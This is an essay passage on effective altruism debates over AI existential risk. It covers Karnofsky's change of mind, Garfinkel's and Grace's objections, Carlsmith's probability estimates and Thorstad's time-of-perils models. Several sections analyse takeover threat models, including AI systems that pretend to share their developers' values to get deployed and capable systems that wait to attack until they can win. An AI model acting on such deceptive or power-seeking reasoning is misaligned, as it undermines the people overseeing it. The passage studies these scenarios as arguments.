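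Matthews also argued that the probabilities were invented. Nobody could tell whether a $1,000 donation to MIRI would reduce the risk by about 10^-17, which would save 10^35 lives on average, or by about 10^-66, which would save practically none. He suspected self-interest as well, since computer scientists had convinced one another that doing computer science was the best way to save the world.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the argument about probabilities in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his site Slate Star Codex. He thought Matthews's figure of 10^-66 was far too small to be a serious estimate of anything. For comparison, he imagined an AI researcher who has won the lottery twice in a row and is about to launch a dangerous machine. A tornado then sweeps the researcher away, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on, all on the day that a presidential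 election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders ends in a tie. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10^-65, ten times Matthews's figure.

Alexander won that point, and more precise numbers wouldn't have helped Matthews's case. If 10^52 lives are at stake, a donation that reduces the risk by one part in a billion billion is still excellent, so an error of a few zeros hardly matters. It would matter a lot if the donation increased the risk, and Matthews suggested that more AI research might bring the disaster closer. In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), Ryan Carey replied that safety work also included political efforts, forecasting and attempts to make safety research advance faster than AI in general. He thought it would be odd if all of these made matters worse.

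Carey's main complaint was that Matthews had attacked an argument that MIRI itself rejected. Yudkowsky had written about Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as a way to raise money. Carey also thought Matthews had treated reasons for uncertainty about AI, such as doubts about whether human-level AI was possible, as reasons to think the chance of success might be almost zero. But another attendee confirmed in the comments under Carey's post that people at the conference had used the argument. The attendee thought that what had really bothered Matthews was meeting so many people who seemed to dismiss or belittle every other cause.

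The Centre for Effective Altruism took the complaint about manners seriously. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty, and pointed out that members focused on AI were a minority. The conference had been less one-sided than the article suggested. Just before the AI panel that Matthews wrote about, the audience heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving towards education, development and renewable energy. Jeff Kaufman also argued for putting global poverty first, in a talk published as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015).

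### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By the time Matthews's article appeared, Karnofsky already believed the danger was real. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he says his most important question had always been why so few relevant experts were concerned. In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject had its experts, and that if they ignored an argument, they could probably refute it. He thought the distinction between tools and agents might well be their refutation.

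That assumption began to weaken in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's concerns or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In January 2014, a conversation about existential risk with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky helped change his view of the people making the argument. He had associated them with Pascal's mugging, but he now saw that the leading figures generally expected to show that the crucial scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

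Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had the greatest effect. When Karnofsky skimmed the book before its publication in 2014, he thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he didn't see any AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had expected didn't exist. He concluded that no field had real expertise in the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and MIRI's researchers.

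All this removed a reason for doubt, but it didn't show that the danger was real. Experts can lack a good rebuttal to a false argument, especially one they have only just started to think about.

Progress in AI gave him more direct evidence. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect, whereas he had expected to see how a tool reached its answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. In 2012 he had known both were possible but had thought them unlikely.

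Karnofsky was also becoming less suspicious of bold reasoning in general. He had believed that good ideas usually came from trial and error, and that clever people reasoning on their own usually went wrong. Reading history changed his mind. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used fairly simple logic to reach conclusions that shocked his contemporaries, such as that slavery should be abolished and women should have equal rights, and many of these conclusions now look far-sighted. This is a weak argument for trusting any particular strange idea, because people remember the eccentrics who were right much better than the ones who were wrong. Karnofsky knew about this bias but thought he had seen too many successes for it to explain them all.

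Open Philanthropy's priorities changed with Karnofsky's views. In 2015 it helped fund a research programme at the Future of Life Institute, the organiser of the Puerto Rico conference, and paid the researcher Daniel Dewey to map the field. Karnofsky worried at first that the cause no longer needed his organisation's money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) recorded a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute, when MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. But during 2015 Karnofsky came to think that transformative AI might arrive sooner than he had supposed. In May 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that AI risk would be one of the year's major priorities. Open Philanthropy also became interested in funding the growth of the effective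 altruism movement, which it had previously avoided.

In 2016 he still thought it reasonable for people with little time to support GiveWell's charities, and he thought someone who cared about future generations could rationally do so. He also warned that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones.

### How much a change of mind proves

Matthews has since changed his mind too. Now an employee of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he looks back on the 2015 conference in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). Velikov's summary quotes him as saying it is now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, gave a similar account to AFP at EA Global in New York in October 2026. He said he had been sceptical when AI became a major cause and had found it "a little bit off-putting", but now thinks he was "totally wrong about it" (*Under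 fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

These reversals are some evidence for the argument about AI, because people don't usually enjoy admitting in public that they were wrong. But people can also change their minds because of friends, employers or fashion. By 2016 Karnofsky was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky acknowledged that his social circle had played a "relatively minor" part in his change of mind, but people are poor judges of how much such things influence them. Matthews now works for an organisation that funds the work he once criticised.

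Contact with believers did not always convert people, though. In 2011 Karnofsky talked to many of the Institute's supporters and came away more doubtful. He had suspected that his objections came from his own ignorance, but by 2012 he was confident that they mattered. This counts against the idea that he simply absorbed the opinions of the people around him. But the believers he met in 2011 had little outside standing. By 2015 believers had Musk's money and Russell's support, and that prestige may have persuaded him.

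Public accounts of people who stopped believing in AI risk are much harder to find. Perhaps few people have made that change, or perhaps those who did had little reason to announce it. Journalists who look for converts at an EA conference will not meet people who have left the movement over its choice of causes.

A change of mind is most informative when people can point to evidence that might have turned out differently. Karnofsky, for example, expected AI systems to be transparent tools, and he was wrong. AI's rapid progress since 2015 is also strong evidence against anyone who thought then that powerful AI was a fantasy. It is weaker evidence that AI will escape human control, and little evidence about whether the early safety work did any good. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews by the blogger henryaj, suggests that the people who saw the danger first may have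 made it worse.

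## Which objections target the argument that AI could end humanity?

Critics in and around effective altruism have disputed almost every step of the argument that AI could end humanity. Some doubt that AI systems will pursue goals single-mindedly, or that their goals will be bad for people. Others doubt that even a very clever machine could defeat everyone else, or that anyone can sensibly assign a probability to an argument with so many steps. Rapid progress in AI has greatly weakened another objection, that powerful AI is decades away, but has had much less effect on the rest. Two of the best-known critics, Ben Garfinkel and Katja Grace, still consider the danger worth taking seriously.

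Garfinkel, a member of the movement, became a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism after graduating in 2016 and later moved to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), a talk at the movement's London conference, he pointed out that almost the whole published case for an AI catastrophe came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. In the typical story, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other machine or person. Somebody gives it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes the world's resources to do so. Garfinkel found it hard to translate this story into anything resembling real machine learning, in which developers shape a system's behaviour as it becomes capable instead of giving it a goal afterwards.

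When Garfinkel took questions on the EA Forum in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, one commenter replied that people on LessWrong had already noticed many of these problems. The commenter also said they were pessimistic mostly for other reasons. Garfinkel had acknowledged in his talk that many people in AI safety had told him their own, different reasons for concern, but they hadn't published them, so nobody else could check them.

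Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps in the argument as she had heard it in many conversations. She allowed that somebody might be able to fill many of them. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and belongs to the community concerned about AI risk, which overlaps heavily with EA.

### Would AI systems want power?

The argument depends on AI systems seeking power because it would help them reach their goals. Grace thinks this makes sense for a utility maximiser, a machine that always takes the action that scores best on a fixed measure of how good the outcome is. Such a machine has a reason to control anything that could affect its score, and it could come into conflict even with people whose goals seem compatible with its own. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube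 could both be satisfied by red cubes, but they will probably fight over energy if it is scarce.

A machine can push towards a goal without being anything like this. Grace describes a spectrum with an ordinary thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A useful cleaning robot could run on a huge set of fixed responses to particular situations and never look for a strange new way to tidy the house. Grace suspects that customers will often prefer such machines, as employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI system could plan Walmart's strategy without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains.

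Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Grace that narrow systems of this kind could exist but wouldn't matter, presumably because somebody would also build more ambitious ones. Later developments partly support him. In one of Grace's more hopeful scenarios, customers mostly wanted systems like the text and image generators of 2022, which turned an input into an output without acting on the world. Companies now compete to sell agents that do act on it. Still, Grace's distinction between pursuing a goal and maximising it holds, because an agent that spends all day fixing a program need not have any goal beyond that task.

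Garfinkel criticised the claim that most possible goals would give a machine a reason to seek power. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he compared this to predicting that aircraft will fly with their windows open. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or shut, only one of more than 10^30 combinations has every window shut. We still expect them all to be shut, because engineers don't choose combinations at random. Similarly, we learn little about a machine's likely goals by counting the possible ones if developers deliberately look for harmless ones.

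This is a good objection to counting, but it assumes that developers can tell which systems are harmless. Carlsmith notes that current methods select systems for their performance on some measurable behaviour, while developers neither directly control nor understand the systems' aims. A system that behaved well only to get deployed would pass the test. Carlsmith adds that such pretence is a fairly specific behaviour that developers will be looking for, and he isn't sure how common it will be.

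Thorstad goes further than Garfinkel. He is a philosopher who debates effective altruists as an outside critic, though Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to the movement, published some of his work. The argument requires AI systems to want enough power to disempower everyone, and a modest interest in extra resources would not be enough. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of the idea that AI would seek power all fail to support a version this strong, and he raises five separate problems for the theorems meant to make the idea precise.

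Grace illustrates the gap with her own life. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe would probably help, but it would be so difficult and expensive that she never considers it. A superintelligent machine would presumably find conquest easier than she would. But nobody has answered the empirical question of whether conquest would be easy enough to be the best way to, say, increase Amazon's market share.

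### Would their values be very different from ours?

Even if AI systems do pursue goals forcefully, Grace thinks those goals needn't perfectly match what people want. People disagree about what is valuable, and would probably still disagree after long reflection, so "human values" cover a range. If an AI system's values fell within that range, letting it shape the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other person shape it.

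Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. If a machine understood everything people enjoy but not their dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose looks dreadful. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but programs trained on photographs hardly ever do. Garfinkel had made a similar point in his talk, that machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters even though nobody can write down exactly how to do either.

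Soares wasn't persuaded by the example of faces. He wanted to see the image that a program trained on faces would rate as most facelike, and he clearly didn't expect it to look human. A program that imitates typical examples stays close to what it has seen, but a powerful system that searches for the highest possible score may end up far from its examples, where its idea of what people want no longer matches what they actually want. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, also think the gap between human values and an AI system's could be larger than people usually acknowledge.

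A machine could also know what people value without caring about it. Language models can now describe human preferences in great detail, so the old fear that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand a request looks weak. But a hostile machine would understand people too. Grace accepts that if training accidentally produced a system that only pretended to share its developers' values, its real values could be almost anything. Her optimism about learning from examples applies only if that doesn't happen, and the face generators aren't evidence that it won't, since they have no reason to pretend.

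An AI's bad goals might also be too short-term to make it dangerous. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build machines that do. Grace admits that training might produce long-term goals anyway.

### Could they defeat humanity?

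Grace disputes the history behind an argument often made in introductions to AI risk, that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent still would dominate humans. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to a vast number of other people, living and dead. Grace therefore thinks we shouldn't expect a machine slightly cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

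Intelligence doesn't reliably bring power either. Elephants are smarter than gnats, for example, but don't rule them. Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. AI systems may also lack money, legal rights, allies and anyone's trust.

A lone genius is a poor comparison for AI because people can copy software. Carlsmith points out that AI systems are much easier to duplicate than brains, and that information passes between them more easily. A company that trains one system as good as a top engineer can run as many copies as its computers allow. Grace concedes much of this. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. Her argument is therefore a better reason to expect humans to lose control slowly than to expect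 them to keep it.

Grace also asks why the same argument doesn't prove that corporations will destroy the world. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. They cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end civilisation. The obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate and whose abilities limit what the whole can do. She replies that anyone who thinks this difference matters should build it into the argument, which otherwise applies equally to corporations and AI.

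Many versions of the argument include an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each improvement halves the time needed to find the next. The intervals are then twelve months, six months, three months and so on, so any number of improvements will fit into two years. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, the two effects cancel out, every improvement takes a year, and there is no intelligence explosion.

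Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on implausible assumptions about growth. Grace similarly objects that technology already helps people improve technology, so it isn't enough to point to a feedback loop without showing that it is fast. Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't need an explosion. In his account, AI systems could take power gradually, although he thinks a slower process would give people a better chance of stopping them.

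### Would there be a warning?

A slow process would probably involve accidents along the way. The pseudonymous writer titotal, who argues with effective altruists on the EA Forum, discusses this in "The Leeroy Jenkins principle", a January 2024 post listed on the forum's *AI risk skepticism* page. The title refers to a video-game player who became famous for charging into battle before his team was ready. Faulty AI systems might likewise turn on people too early, and if some did so and failed in public, humanity would be warned.

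Garfinkel also expects that if AI spreads gradually through the economy, fundamental safety problems will show up in systems that aren't yet powerful enough to ruin everything. He compares this with climate change. Governments have not handled it well, but people are still much better off than if the climate had changed completely overnight.

Carlsmith agreed that there would probably be warnings. They were one reason he gave a 35% chance that AI systems would never do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, even if unsafe systems were tempting to deploy. But he expected less responsible developers to carry on after a warning, and others to feel pressure to keep up. Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, doubted that there was much room for a useful warning, because the system would have to be strong enough to do great harm but too weak to end humanity.

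A capable system that understood its situation might also wait to attack until it could win. The systems that attacked early would be incompetent, and developers might fix their particular faults and believe they had solved the problem. The argument for early warnings is therefore strongest if many companies build many flawed systems, because a single premature attack would be enough to reveal the danger.

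### Putting numbers on the argument

Carlsmith gave each of his six conditional claims a probability. Several outside reviewers then did the same, including Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expected AI of the kind Carlsmith described by about 2030. Open Philanthropy later funded a review of the report by 21 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). Their figures in the table date from May 2023.

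| Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Super-forecasters | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans becomes feasible | 65% | 30% | 80% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 15% | 58% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 25% | 90% |
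| Practically all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 5% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 40% | 98% |
| *All six multiplied together* | 5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 44% |
| *Overall estimate each gave* | 5% | 0.4% | 1% | 65% |

The superforecasters thought the first three claims were more likely than Carlsmith did, and the others far less likely. They expected people to build dangerous AI and then mostly contain it. They also doubted that losing power to machines would necessarily be a catastrophe, which is partly a moral question. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave that claim 50% because he thought the machines' values would probably be only subtly wrong and might even be better than ours. Thorstad's overall estimate was 0.00002%, or one in five million, mainly because he gave the third claim 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%.

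Modest changes to Carlsmith's inputs change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to just under 2%. His own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, before he raised it above 10% in 2022. When he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about this kind of risk than he thought was typical at Anthropic.

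Some people think the method produces figures that are too low, a problem Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses three reasons this might happen. First, people find it hard to imagine that the earlier claims have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for instance, many precautions must have failed, and that ought to raise the estimate for what comes next. Second, people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so every extra stage lowers the total. Ten stages at 90% each give only 35%. Third, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

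The table partly supports this worry. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their separate figures, partly because multiplying the median answers to several questions doesn't give the median of everyone's totals. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called 5% much too low and put his own figure at 77% or more. He would instead calculate the chance that humanity survives, because he thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right.

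Carlsmith answers that some events do require many steps, and that reducing an argument to one or two claims can hide them. He tried a version with only three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but the dispute is over whether anyone can estimate them well. The same doubt applies to people who just state that the risk is 80%.

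### Who is making the estimates?

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster within the movement and co-founder of the group Samotsvety, published a "highly personal skepticism braindump" about AI risk on the EA Forum in January 2023. He objected to long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts, and to selection effects in who makes and hears the arguments. Readers gave the post 442 points, compared with 287 for Grace's list.

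One objection is that words such as "goal", "intelligence" and "power" may fit real AI systems only roughly. Errors can then build up over the course of the argument, even if each step looks reasonable. Garfinkel had similar doubts about relying on "optimisation power" and on thought experiments about paperclips.

Selection affects the arguments as well as the people. Those who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to spend years improving the case for that view, while those who find the idea silly usually have little reason to write a careful refutation. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, a sympathetic response to Garfinkel's talk, complains that the field has no good critics, meaning qualified people seriously invested in refuting the arguments. Carlsmith acknowledged that his friends and colleagues, like him, were heavily selected for being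 worried, and he tried to allow for this in his figures.

None of this refutes the argument. Seismologists also work with people who take earthquakes seriously, but they can regularly test their views against real earthquakes, while people who study human extinction get no such feedback. Garfinkel suggested that members of the movement watch for "justification drift", in which their interest in AI stays constant while the reasons for it keep changing, and suspect themselves of motivated reasoning if they see it.

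Selection is also the main problem with a February 2026 survey of people who were going to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The summit's organisers ran the survey, and 59 respondents agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

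These figures are much higher than Carlsmith's original 5%, but the question was broader. It covered the period up to 2100 instead of 2070, wasn't limited to AI, and included disempowerment that might not be a catastrophe. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

A commenter on the results complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, recommended essays by some of the most central of them, and then reported what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. One organiser accepted that the guests were selected this way, but replied that many had considered these questions long before and that their answers varied widely. Another commenter named groups with different outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers, who would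 probably have lowered the average, and MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who would probably have raised it.

The survey is decent evidence of what one influential circle believes, but not of what people would conclude if they studied the argument without already being worried. The superforecasters are closer to that second group, and their estimate was 1%. However, they earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2070.

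### What recent progress has changed

Several of Carlsmith's reviewers were sceptical partly because they thought powerful AI was a long way off. Garfinkel gave it a 30% chance by 2070, and the philosopher David Wallace gave it 10%. Both figures now look far too low. Companies already sell AI agents that make plans and carry them out. The typical respondent to the February 2026 survey gave AI an even chance of being able, by 2033, to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those respondents were selected for worrying about AI, but the superforecasters, who were not, had already given Carlsmith's first claim 80%.

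The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion is also less hypothetical than it was, because AI systems now write code for the companies that build their successors. But Grace's point that a loop can exist without being fast still stands. The loop's speed depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

Progress in AI raises the overall estimates much less than one might expect. If Carlsmith's first claim is certain and his other figures stay the same, his estimate rises from 5% to 8%, or to 10% if the second claim is certain too. The same two changes raise Garfinkel's estimate from 0.4% to 1.7%. So a person can accept that powerful AI agents are almost here and still be a sceptic. The real effect is probably larger, because the other claims depend partly on when such agents arrive. Carlsmith thought safe systems might not be so hard to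 build partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress, but researchers may have only a few years.

Some sceptics still doubt that powerful AI will arrive soon. James Fodor, who wrote on the EA Forum in May 2025 about why he was "still skeptical" that AI would match human abilities by 2030, followed it in April 2026 with "Against Credulous AI Hype". In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the models behind *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. Exposing a model's faults is useful, but its forecast can still turn out roughly right. Other recent objections don't depend on timing. In March 2026 Matthew Barnett argued on the Forum that the risks from AI are not fundamentally unique. Garfinkel's warning about justification drift also applies to sceptics if their doubts stay constant while their reasons change.

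The objections about values are the hardest to settle, because making a system more capable doesn't reveal its aims and may make it better at hiding them. Even the leaders at the 2026 summit disagreed. Some thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable.

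## Which objections accept the danger but reject the priority?

Effective altruists who think AI might well destroy humanity but still give to malaria charities have two main kinds of reason. Some think Bostrom and his successors have overstated how much good it does to lower the risk, because humanity may not last long even if it survives this century, or because people who never come to exist lose nothing. Others accept that success would be hugely valuable but doubt that anyone knows how to achieve it with money. Supporters of AI safety often reply that a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are already alive, so nobody needs to accept longtermism to want to prevent it. That is a very good argument for governments to spend more on the problem, but a weaker one for donors who could fund mosquito nets instead.

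### The size of the future

The argument under attack goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might build computers around each star that perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so the computers could simulate 10^25 people per star, or 10^38 in total. Each century of delay in building them therefore loses about 10^38 potential lives, or 10^29 a second. If only biological people count, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

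Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though figures like these seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to hasten or delay expansion into space by more than a few decades. Starting late therefore loses very little value compared with never starting. Cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For a utilitarian who wants as much wellbeing as possible, Bostrom says, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

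Bostrom thinks the conclusion also holds for people who value friendship, achievement or good character, as long as they think more of these is better. In a later passage, which Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) quotes, he suggests that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

### If the danger never goes away

Thorstad accepts the moral assumptions but disputes the arithmetic. He set out his argument, which starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) and developed it in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023).

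Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The whole future is then worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one, compared with 999v if the risk is 0.1%. Anyone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high should therefore expect humanity's future to be short.

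Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century goes up by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is this century's v plus the value of the future that follows. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk. In a more dangerous world, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect to survive for less time, and the two effects cancel exactly. If r is 20% and f is 10%, this century's risk falls from 20% to 18%, and the gain is 0.1v, or a tenth of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century.

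Reducing the risk this century is worth far more if the danger then passes. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth about 1,000v instead of 5v, so the same cut of two percentage points gains about 20v, or 200 times as much. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about risk after this century.

A tenth of a century of human existence is still an enormous amount of good, so Thorstad's result doesn't by itself put existential risk below malaria. But it can greatly reduce the advantage of existential-risk work, as a rough comparison shows. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill have suggested that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, an estimate quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad, 2025). At GiveWell's $5,500 per life, $1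 billion spent on nets would save about 180,000 children, who might gain 11 million years of life in total. A century with ten billion people alive at any time contains a trillion years of life. If the risk stays at 20% per century, a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving humanity is worth 50 million years of life, nearly five times as much as the nets. If the risk falls to 0.1% next century, that chance is worth ten billion years, about 900 times as much as the nets.

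So the lead shrinks from a factor of 900 to a factor of five, and it could easily disappear if Greaves and MacAskill slightly overestimate what $1 billion can do.

Thorstad looks for ways to restore the high value of reducing risk without assuming that the danger will pass. Later centuries might be more valuable, for instance, because more people will be alive and their lives will be better. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, the 10% cut is worth 0.5v at a 20% risk. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v, and with the cube, 60.5v. At a risk of 0.2%, the three figures are 50v, about 50,000v and about 75 million v. Growth therefore strengthens the case for reducing risk, but far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists.

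Exponential growth would restore the pessimists' case for prioritising existential risk. At a 20% risk per century, the expected value of the future becomes infinite if value grows by just 25% per century for ever. Thorstad replies that nothing grows exponentially for ever. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year, for example, would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries. He is surely right, but a civilisation that grew very fast for a few centuries before dying out could still contain far more value than his simple model allows.

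### Will the danger pass?

The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, and Ord defends a version in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord writes that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He thinks this can't continue, and that over the next few centuries humanity will therefore either act to protect itself or very probably be ruined.

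How much the hypothesis helps depends on how soon the danger passes and how low the risk then falls. Thorstad gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% in each case:

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

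He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but will probably live a long and happy life if they survive it. It makes sense for this person to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year is almost certain to die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Ord hopes the risk will fall as humanity matures, becoming more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds this short on detail and argues that unity, for example, would make much less difference than the hypothesis requires. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, its reasons for reducing existential risk would become at most 20 times as strong. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, they would become less than seven times as strong.

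Leopold Aschenbrenner, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, argued in 2020 that a sensible society will put more and more of its resources into safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption does people less good and they have more to lose. Some economists think rich countries start to clean up their pollution for the same reason. In Aschenbrenner's model, this shift towards safety can eventually drive existential risk towards zero.

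Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts it for several reasons. In the model, consumption causes the risk, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered pandemics blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, which is why Ord himself opposes developing such machines. Finally, Aschenbrenner assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but safety benefits the whole world, so every country has a reason to let the others pay for it.

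Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the danger. This is probably the argument that matters most to people in AI safety. A superintelligence that shared human values might prevent anyone from building a hostile one, stop pandemics and help people spread to other stars. Rethink Priorities divides this argument into 18 premises. Five come from Carlsmith's argument that AI is dangerous. Others are that friendly AI could deal with every other existential risk and keep doing so indefinitely, and that the resulting future would be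 good, including for animals. The argument could fail in many ways. For example, AI might make the world richer without making it safer, or speed up dangerous biology research.

Rethink Priorities thinks it reasonable to give this whole version of the hypothesis a low probability, perhaps below 1%. If each of the 18 premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be under 2%. But Rethink Priorities warns that some of the premises may be unnecessary, and multiplying so many has the same drawbacks as multiplying Carlsmith's six. Thorstad's omission is still a large one, since many people who put AI first do so because they think it will decide what happens to all the other risks.

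### Is a 1% chance enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell, 2025) that all these doubts miss the point, because the hypothesis needn't be probable. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, which makes the 10% cut worth 0.1v. You give the remaining 1% to the possibility that the risk will fall to one in a million after this century, which would make the cut worth about 20,000v. The cut's expected value is then about 200v, almost all of it from the possibility you gave 1%.

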